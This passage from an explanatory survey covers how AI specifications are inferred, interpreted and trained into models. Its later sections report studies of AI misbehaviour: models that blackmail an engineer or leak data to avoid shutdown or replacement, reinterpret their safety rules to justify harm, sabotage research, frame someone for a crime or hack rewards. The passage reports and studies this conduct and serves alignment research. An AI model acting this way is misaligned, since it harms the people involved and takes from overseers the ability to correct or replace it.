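A later paper, *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), reports gains over the original algorithm in every setting, but common datasets in which the two replies differ only subtly remained hard. *What's In My Human Feedback?* uses sparse autoencoders (networks that break text down into a limited number of recognizable features) instead of asking a model for explanations. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal, which suggests that a short summary can keep most of what is predictable about preferences.

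### Executors

A list of principles does not determine what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three roles. A *discoverer* proposes the principles, an *annotator* decides which reply each principle favors, and an *executor* turns the principles into a decision.

Suppose a user asks when the buses to the airport leave. Reply A gives the correct times in a long paragraph. Reply B is a short list with one wrong time. The constitution has three principles:

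| Principle | Share of past choices it matched | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the more accurate reply | 70% | A |
| Select the shorter reply | 62% | B |
| Select the reply that uses a list | 58% | B |

An executor that counts votes (*majority vote*, in Clifford and colleagues' terms) selects B, while one that follows the applicable principle with the best record (*priority vote*) selects A. When all three principles apply, the two executors disagree on two of the eight possible vote patterns, those in which the other two principles both vote against the one with the best record.

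The rule lists in earlier sections did not need an executor, because a permitted case had to satisfy every rule. Neither bus reply satisfies all three principles, so applying them the same way would reject both. A constitution needs an executor to complete it, much as an exemplar list needs a closure rule, so publishing only the principles leaves out part of the specification.

A third option is to give a language model the constitution and both replies and ask which reply is better. This *judge* would probably give a wrong departure time more weight than formatting. But the constitution doesn't include that priority, so the judge would be adding a rule.

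One could write the executor as a *decision tree*, which checks one vote at a time until it can decide. This is easy for priority vote. With 29 principles, any of which may be irrelevant to a pair, the tree has 59 endpoints. For majority vote, Clifford and colleagues prove that the number of endpoints is exponential in the number of principles. Suppose all 29 principles apply. The tree can select A only after finding 15 votes for A, since otherwise the unchecked votes could still give B a majority. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each endpoint that selects A covers at most 2¹⁴ vote patterns. A wins in 2²⁸ patterns, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 endpoints.

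This is a blow-up in the strict sense, and it is provable because the votes are formal objects, even though the principles are not. The blow-up comes from the format, since a program that keeps a running count needs only a few lines, just as auxiliary variables shortened rule lists. The result explains why a small decision tree, which an auditor could read, tends to behave more like priority vote than majority vote.

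### How much of the original choices survives

Clifford and colleagues measured the effect of the executor on three datasets: AlpacaEval (instruction following), PRISM (conversations with people from many countries, often about values) and Chatbot Arena. They used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, they selected 30 principles one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved majority vote on the training choices. They then tested each resulting constitution on new pairs from the same dataset, using 128 pairs for AlpacaEval and 400 for each of the others.

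They also tested a refined version of the method, which discards weak principles early. For middling principles, it shows the model pairs where the principle fails and pairs where it succeeds, then asks for a better wording. The original method produced principles that rarely apply, such as preferring the reply with "more specific hashtags". Refined principles are generally broader and often include exceptions, such as preferring specifics except when the user wants brevity.

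The table shows averages over the 18 combinations. LightGBM is a program that combines many small decision trees.

| Executor | Matches with human choices, original | Matches with human choices, refined | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
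| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Guessing would match 50 percent of the choices, so even the best of these constitutions recovers only part of them. Refinement raised majority vote's score by 3.9 points but the judge's by only one, which is within the margin of error. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge had been compensating for vague principles with its own preferences. If so, part of its 64.5 percent score is due to those preferences rather than the constitution.

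With the original principles, the judge and majority vote on average both matched the human choice on about 49 percent of pairs, both missed it on 24 percent, and split on 27 percent. After refinement, both matched it on 54 percent, while the share both missed stayed at 24 percent, so on balance the gain came from pairs on which the two had split.

Replacing the annotator also changes the outcome. When two different models both marked an original principle as relevant, they agreed on which reply it favored in 72.2 percent of pairs. Refining the wording of the principles barely changed this, raising agreement to 73.0 percent. When a single model judged the original principles repeatedly, its answers matched in only 80.5 percent of pairs, even with the temperature setting, which controls randomness, at 0. More than half of the disagreement between models may therefore come from ordinary inconsistency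 within each model, with differences in how they interpret the principles adding about eight points.

Agreement also varied widely depending on which models were compared. On the original principles, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78 to 80 percent of pairs, nearly as often as one model agrees with itself. Agreement with GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, was always between 65 and 67 percent. More capable models may interpret principles more similarly, but the margins of error are too wide to be confident of this.

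Constitutions with similar accuracy can contain different principles. On PRISM, DeepSeek's constitution matched 65.7 percent of the test choices and GPT-4o-mini's matched 66.0 percent, with each model acting as its own judge. DeepSeek's list includes understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's includes inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. An auditor who saw only one of these lists could easily mistake it for the only explanation of the data.

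### Lost information and noisy choices

The round trip fails to recover about a third of the choices, but no summary could have recovered all of them, because people make slips and may choose differently on another day. If everyone followed the same constitution but slipped on one choice in five, even a perfect summary with a perfect executor would match only 80 percent of the choices. Asking people to choose twice could reveal such slips. If the slips were independent, people would repeat their own choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

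An experiment by Findeis and colleagues can be used to roughly separate noise in the choices from other losses, without repeated choices. They reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, so that the data favored the worse replies. A judge without a constitution matched 27 percent of the reversed choices, so it would have matched 73 percent of the originals. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o matched 66 percent. But the one-line principle "select the reply that you would normally reject" should score 73 percent, provided the judge follows it. Noise in the choices cannot explain the seven-point gap, because it affects both figures equally. Either the constitution lost something or the judge did not follow it properly. In a larger run with 324 training pairs, the gap was five points.

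In one case, the failure clearly came from the model applying the constitutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that GPT-4o received for the reversed data. Anthropic's Claude models followed the best of these constitutions much better, though with some loss.

Disagreement between people can look like noise too. Findeis and colleagues compared constitutions for two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. One group's constitutions favored concise replies, while the other's often favored more detail, and each worked best for its own group. If the two groups' choices were pooled, these preferences would partly cancel out, and a single constitution would treat many consistent choices as errors. This may be one reason Chatbot Arena, with its many users and topics, was the hardest dataset for Clifford and colleagues. With refined principles, the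 judge matched 61 percent of choices there, compared with 68 percent on each of the other two datasets.

The limit of 30 principles probably reduces accuracy very little. Clifford and colleagues found that accuracy under majority vote hardly improved beyond 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena it fell, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

Leaving things out can improve a summary. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons behind possible choices and condense them into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth for movies. For movies, wines and moral dilemmas, these dimensions cover only about 14 to 17 percent of the variation among the options. Yet in experiments with 450 people choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, a model restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than one restricted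 to random dimensions. Most of the variation is presumably irrelevant to people's choices, much as alphabetical order is irrelevant to choosing a university.

The same experiments also tested a more direct way to recover the reasons behind choices. After each choice, the program displayed the preferences it had inferred, and the participant could remove or correct them. The corrections could improve predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles. These corrections provide information that no analysis of the choices alone can supply, but collecting them requires access to the people who made the choices.

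### Constitutional AI

The opposite translation, from principles to labels, is older. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a two-phase method that replaced human labels for harmful behavior with a written list of principles.

The first phase turns principles into demonstrations. Researchers give a model requests that are likely to produce harmful replies. A copy of the model criticizes each reply using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises its reply. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers train a new model on the revisions.

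In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of replies, and a model judges which reply better follows a randomly chosen principle. These judgments replace human choices in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies like the preferred ones.

Choosing a principle at random is also an executor. In the bus example, it would select reply A one time in three and reply B two times in three. Labels for the same pair would contradict each other, and with enough of them the model would learn something close to a count of how many principles favour each reply. If whoever wrote the constitution thought that accuracy should come first, the labels would not reflect it.

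Principles make a specification easy to change, because developers can edit a sentence and generate new labels instead of retraining thousands of human annotators. But the labels depend on how the judging model interprets the sentence. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes an example in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and made opposite decisions based on the same rule against letting humans come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator to protect them. When the researchers later said that some time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might harm them more.

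### Measuring ambiguity in a rule

To measure such differences, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* rewrites 56 principles from an early constitution for Claude as rules that a single reply either satisfies or breaks. It uses 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and a panel of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

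Their measure of disagreement is *entropy*. If a share P(y) of the interpreters reaches verdict y, the entropy is

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts, it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the interpreters split evenly. For a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72 and two give 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations tested, and for two rules, in more than 85 percent. One of these two requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge for a reply such as a pancake recipe. Constitutional AI has no explicit check for whether a rule applies, which may account for much of the disagreement. Annotators in Clifford and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, could call a principle irrelevant.

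The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to tell every model how to read the rule, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. The *narrow* strategy, which resembles textualism, has a model keep closely to the rule's words, while the *broad* strategy, which resembles purposivism, has it consider what the rule is for. Without instructions, all five models tended toward broad readings, though not for every rule.

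They tested the strategies on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Leaving the strategy open produced the highest or nearly the highest entropy for all five. Most strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

Narrowing the choice of strategies does not guarantee more agreement, although the paper argues that in principle it cannot increase entropy. Suppose ten of the twelve strategies lead to "complies" and two to "does not comply", which gives an entropy of 0.65. If only four strategies remain, including those two, the models split evenly and the entropy rises to 1. Only prescribing a single strategy removes this source of disagreement completely, and the models could still disagree if they apply it differently.

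The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. For this, one model played 12 interpreters by adopting each strategy in turn. A smaller model proposed revisions, either by repeated prompting or after reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement and penalized large edits. The table shows the results for five rules that had divided the 12 interpreters most, averaged over the 5,000 conversations:

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
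|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | respect | not violate | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

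If one of the 12 dissented in every conversation, the average would be about 0.413. An average of 0.033 is equivalent to one dissenter in roughly 8 percent of conversations, so the improvement is large.

Some of the drop in entropy probably comes from making the rule less demanding. A pancake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the revised one. A rule that permitted everything would have an entropy of zero. The penalty for large edits guards against the worst cases, as does a check by seven human annotators, most of whom saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected revisions. Still, the revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to support it, so a developer who wanted the first would have lost it.

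It is also unclear whether the revised rules would help different models agree, because a single model played all 12 interpreters. Clifford and colleagues' refinement gives reason for doubt, since it brought executors closer together but barely affected how often different models agreed about what a principle favored.

### Decided cases as precedents

Courts have long had to apply vague rules consistently, and they rely on examples as well as better wording. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) illustrates this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's famous rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, strollers, an ambulance on a call or a military truck mounted as a memorial. Definitions and exceptions help only so far, because their words also need interpreting.

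On Hart's account, a rule has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where judges must use discretion. A court's decision in a fringe case becomes a precedent that later courts follow in similar cases. As precedents accumulate, they clarify what the rule means, and people can predict how it will apply to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further, treating the decided cases, more than the general rules, as the substance of the law. One advantage of relying on cases is that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the reason for it. For example, a cyclist and a landscape gardener might both want trucks kept out of a park, one for safety and the other to protect the lawn.

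Caputo proposes using cases in the same way for language models. When members of the public choose a constitutional principle such as fairness, a model would generate situations where the principle might apply, and the participants would decide each one. Their decisions would accompany the principle and show what its supporters meant by it. But the model may stay close to the word's core meaning and so miss the cases where guidance would be most useful.

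A related approach, developed at the University of Washington, starts from cases. As Caputo describes it in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, experts discuss a few legal questions and name the features that affect their answers, such as the user's age. A language model then varies these features to produce new versions of each question, and members of the public judge the replies. When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet used such a collection to train a language model.

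A decided case does not determine how to extrapolate from it. Caputo takes up Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others. Hart gives the example of a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do the same. The son cannot tell from the act alone whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat afterward.

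The same problem arises in the park. Suppose a court has excluded a car and admitted a stroller, and must now rule on a motorized wheelchair. The wheelchair has a motor like the car but is slow like the stroller, so the two precedents support opposite rulings. A third decision would settle the matter for wheelchairs but would not show whether the court based it on speed, size or the user's need.

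As with the robot's drying rule, the number of examples needed depends on what the reader assumes in advance, and real cases have no finite list of features that might matter.

Experts can supply such an assumption by naming the relevant features, but Caputo objects that this also narrows the range of views the cases can represent. He would rather have the public discuss which similarities should count, giving reasons the way legal opinions do. That discussion would produce general statements about how to read the cases, and as Hart noted, rules for interpretation are themselves written in general terms that need interpreting. The 12 legal strategies in the WildChat experiments are rules of this kind, and models followed them with uneven success.

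## Training on documents about a specification and on demonstrations of it

The son in Hart's example would have a better idea of what to copy if his father also explained why he takes off his hat. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on language models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained a model on documents explaining the behavior they wanted before training it on demonstrations of that behavior.

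### The stages of training

Developers start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of conversations, including demonstrations of the behavior their specification describes.

Li and colleagues insert a stage called *model spec midtraining* between these two. In this form of synthetic document training, the model continues to predict words, but now in machine-written documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an adaptation in which the documents imitated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers. The documents serve as a rule list with commentary, and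 the demonstrations that follow serve as an exemplar list.

*Deliberative alignment*, an older method, also uses both forms. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), it has four steps:

1. Put the relevant part of the specification in the prompt, and have a model reason in writing about a request before answering it.
2. Delete the specification from the prompt, but keep the answer and the reasoning, which refers to the specification.
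3. Fine-tune a model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the specification without seeing it.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a grading model that can see the specification.

OpenAI objects to using labeled examples alone because the model has to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior" from them. Constitutional AI has the same drawback, since the model never learns the text of the principles. Li and colleagues based their main comparison on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning.

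### Two explanations for the same cheese preferences

In the first experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a general preference for affordable things or for American things, or they could be only about cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

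The out-of-distribution tests covered topics unrelated to cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that received the documents and ordinary assistant training, but no cheese conversations, showed weaker effects. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds.

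The cheese conversations do not include the reason for the preferences, just as the recordings of the delivery robot did not show why it avoided the loading dock. A developer could rule out one explanation with a better-chosen demonstration, such as picking a cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one. But this only works for ambiguities the developer has noticed, whereas a stated reason may also resolve ones the developer missed.

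The documents acted roughly like a closure rule, since they influenced which unlisted preferences the model derived from the listed ones. Unlike intersection, which gives the same answer every time, the documents only changed how often a model chose certain options, and no theorem predicts by how much.

### Repeating the cheese experiment

Documents full of praise for America could make a model more pro-American without affecting what it learns from cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore looked for an interaction between the two kinds of training. If T is the rate at which a model shows the trait, the interaction is

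T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 50 percent with documents only, 45 percent with cheese conversations only and 70 percent with both. The documents add 10 points without the cheese conversations and 25 points with them, so the interaction is 15 points. If the interaction were zero, the documents would have the same effect with or without the cheese conversations.

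Baines and colleagues measured the interaction on six models, in percentage points:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly above zero, one (Gemma's 4.3) is marginal, and the other five are compatible with no interaction. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". Some of the original data and scoring code was not public, so their reproduction is approximate. They also trained each version only once. Still, the Llama result for affordability is a reason not to rely on a document to settle what a particular set of examples means.

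### An email agent that learns it may be replaced

In the second experiment, which concerns safety, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with one question and one answer, but the test involved long contexts and tools, and the model had to accept its own replacement to behave well.

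The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. The last two columns give results from Baines and colleagues, who reran the test on the trained models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% | 47.9% | 14.0% |
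| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% | 3.3% | 10.7% |

According to Li and colleagues, neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to matching the combination. This clearly holds for Qwen2.5, where adding documents to the demonstrations removed most of the remaining harmful actions. It is less convincing for Qwen3, where demonstrations with reasoning had already reduced the rate of harmful actions to 14 percent, and adding documents lowered it by only three more points in the retest.

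Training on documents also partly replaced the need for written reasoning in the demonstrations. Both models did better when trained on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning than when trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could be useful to developers who want to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and would rather not train it directly, since training it to look right might make it less informative.

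This experiment trained models on the documents after assistant training, instead of before it as is usual. In the comments on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explains that the aim was to find out whether the method would help with production models. A reader had argued that the order matters a great deal. In the reader's view, a base model has no identity yet, so it may take the documents as a description of itself. A model that already has a concept of itself might instead conclude that its developers want a certain performance, and provide it. The experiment did not compare the two orders, so it cannot show whether this happens.

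### Savings in demonstrations

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding the documents lowered the rate of harmful actions at every number of demonstrations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to match the results of training on demonstrations alone. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations didn't include written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did. The largest set of demonstrations was 64 times the size of the smallest, so 60 times is close to the largest reduction the comparison could detect.

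These ratios do not count the documents. If demonstrations average 500 tokens, the documents contain as much text as 82,000 demonstrations, more than the largest set in the experiment. The method is therefore attractive when good demonstrations are hard to obtain, but it may not reduce the total amount of training.

The advantage also shrinks with more demonstrations. With enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about equally well with and without documents, and both rates approached zero. Li and colleagues conclude that midtraining might not add much to a large amount of reasoning training, although a harder test could still reveal a difference. They trained only one model for each point in this part of the study, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

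### Rules, reasons and subrules

A developer with room for a longer specification could use the space to explain the existing rules or to add more detailed ones. Li and colleagues compared these options with three specifications based on the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules until the specification was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text.

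Both longer specifications reduced harmful actions in the email test compared with the bare rules. They also reduced *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

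The last two specifications are equally long, so length cannot explain the difference between them. It probably arises because a model can find a gap between subrules more easily than a reading that defeats a rule's stated purpose. The advantage of reasons was large on Qwen2.5 but only two points on Qwen3, which had little policy misuse to begin with.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a different set of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and favoring America. One version gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them. A third derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.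 The training combined documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

The models learned these explanations. When asked about their choices, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited American interests. But the three versions differed little in tests of harmful behavior, honesty and ability. In the email test, the two versions without a value behind the rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the third took them about as often as the original. When Khursheed and colleagues later rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, all three argued about equally often that the rule against harm did not apply.

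The two studies may be compatible, because the reasons in the email experiment addressed the temptations in the test, while America's reputation is a rather remote reason not to harm anyone. If this explains the difference, a developer should not expect just any explanation to help. But Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once, on a single small model, so they could also have missed a modest benefit.

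### A few contrary demonstrations

Real collections of demonstrations contain mistakes. Baines and colleagues tested how well the documents protect against them by replacing some of the roughly 10,000 demonstrations in the email experiment with replies that violated the specification. Replacing 2 percent, or about 200, raised the Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful actions from 6 to 31 percent with midtraining and from 44 to 65 percent without it. Replacing 20 percent raised the rate with midtraining to 67 percent, as high as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the demonstrations were replaced.

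Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5. Baines and colleagues point out that this curve started at about 50 percent with no contrary demonstrations, whereas the same training gave 5 percent in the main experiment. Starting so near the original rate left the curve little room to rise.

They also built a test that resembles the cheese experiment. A model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter with rules about qualifications and whose turn it is. Another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The 8,192 demonstrations fit both sets of documents, because the crew chosen under the charter is always the cheapest one. In the tests, the cheapest crew is never the one the charter would select.

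| Documents | Followed the documents after ambiguous demonstrations | Followed the documents after 2% contrary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Dispatchers choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents thus almost entirely determined the model's choice, as in the cheese experiment. But replacing 164 demonstrations was enough to outweigh documents amounting to 190 million tokens of training. The model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, and the pattern held for smaller models too.

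This result would not be surprising in formal constraint inference, where one demonstration is enough to disprove a rule. The contrary demonstrations were also the only ones that gave any evidence about which motive should prevail. But a developer whose data contains errors would want the model to follow the charter. The failure would also be hard to notice in conversation, because the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the contrary demonstrations as without them.

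### Rules that no demonstration shows

Documents would be most valuable if they could teach rules that the demonstrations leave out. To test whether they can, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses but covered all seven in the documents. The models learned the five perfectly, even without the documents. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent on a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without giving worked examples, so some of the benefit of reading about a rule apparently comes from the examples.

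Demonstrations can even weaken rules they don't show. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", with features such as a double semicolon at the end of every line, and described eight of its rules in documents. They fine-tuned models on programs that demonstrated four of them. In the largest model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 percent with no demonstrations to 91 percent with all 1,024 training examples, while use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 percent. Perhaps the model treated a feature's absence from the programs as a sign not to use it, much as the hull method forbids whatever no demonstrator has done.

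The type of training that follows the documents also matters. In another version of the voyage test, a model trained on charter documents and then fine-tuned on ambiguous demonstrations was 34 points more likely to follow the charter than a control model. Reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases, without written reasoning, reduced the advantage to 8 points.

Google DeepMind had somewhat better results with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved results on every safety test, including long conversations with an adversary. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the demonstrations. But the team worked on midtraining for many weeks before it had any success, and its early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

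The same team found that demonstrations that are each reasonable can together teach the wrong behavior. To teach good judgment about when to act, it generated conversations in which the model asked for clarification of a vague request. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?", because none of the demonstrations showed when *not* to ask. The team now searches its data for such patterns before training and mixes in ordinary conversations.

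### Existing associations

Documents seem to work better when they add a connection than when they contradict one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward by cheating, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model in the prompt that cheating is acceptable during training prevents this, presumably because cheating then no longer suggests a bad character.

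Jose and Stastny tried to do the same by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure where higher is worse, while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

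A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. The original model did not associate the two. This time the documents worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny place the cheese experiment in the same category, because pretraining does not strongly link cream cheese to either affordability or patriotism. They tested one model and one training environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might overcome associations the model already has.

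OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well in fictional dilemmas. After reasoning training, a model similar in size to o4-mini showed no clear benefit in realistic tests, and it did about as well when the documents described AI systems that chose badly. The documents were stories and reports, not explanations of a specification, and OpenAI listed knowledge of the model's own specification as something to try next. Anthropic's experiments on Claude, which included documents explaining a specification, found improvements that lasted through later reinforcement learning.

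## Claude's training against harmful actions in ethical dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including its then-newest Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data that might correct this behavior. Much of the data comes from Claude's constitution, a specification of how Anthropic wants its models to think, behave and set priorities. Some experiments used examples based on the constitution, and others used documents about it.

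### The tests and the models

A *honeypot* is a test scenario that gives a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which the unethical options are to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The blackmail scenario resembles the email test in the previous section. The model's goal is to serve American interests. An employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model with the approval of the company's leaders, and the model learns that he is having an affair. Models that fail often call blackmail an ethical gray area, then argue that they cannot serve their goal once they are wiped.

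The researchers also asked questions about the constitution and ran Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehavior than the honeypots do.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, all now several generations old. Their pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

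### Examples selected by outcome

The first attempt was to train on scenarios much like the honeypot tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, including some in which an AI could protect itself by sabotaging a competing system. A judge model then removed every transcript in which the assistant acted harmfully. This left about 10,000 transcripts, totaling 30 million tokens. Training Sonnet 4 on them reduced its average rate of harmful actions on the three tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

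The filter checks only whether the assistant avoided the unethical option, so an assistant that never considers that option passes along with one that refuses it on principle. In one transcript, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It declines, but most of the passage that Kutasov and colleagues quote is about its goals and the rival's safety record, and its objection to sabotage is one sentence. A model trained on such transcripts sees the right action but learns little about why it was right.

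The filter may also have changed the data very little. If Sonnet 4 took the harmful action as often in the training scenarios as in the tests, 78 percent of its responses would have passed the filter, and most of the training text would have been what the model already tended to write.

To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) while generating the transcripts, then deleted them before training. Deliberative alignment also removes its specification before training. The most effective instructions told the assistant to reflect on the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception and object openly to unjust rules, but leave final decisions to humans. Training on the resulting transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered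 it to about 1 percent.

The researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so differences in quantity do not explain the gap between 15 and 3 percent. They conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but the instructions probably improved the actions too. In one of the new transcripts, an assistant that could falsify performance data plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The fishing-boat assistant, in the passage quoted, only rules out sabotage. Comparing identical actions with and without reasons would separate the two effects.

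The "reasons" are also part of the visible response. For all these datasets, Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons privately before it answers.

A training example can also teach more when its instructions make good behavior less likely. One variant placed an instruction to stop at nothing in pursuit of the model's goals before well-behaved responses, and kept it there during training. The model had to learn to behave well despite the instruction, which lowered the rate of harmful actions by more.

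### Advice to people with a dilemma

If a model trained on scenarios like the test's honeypots learns only how to act in those scenarios, its score improves but the test no longer detects the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training examples that were unlike the honeypots but would still improve behavior in them.

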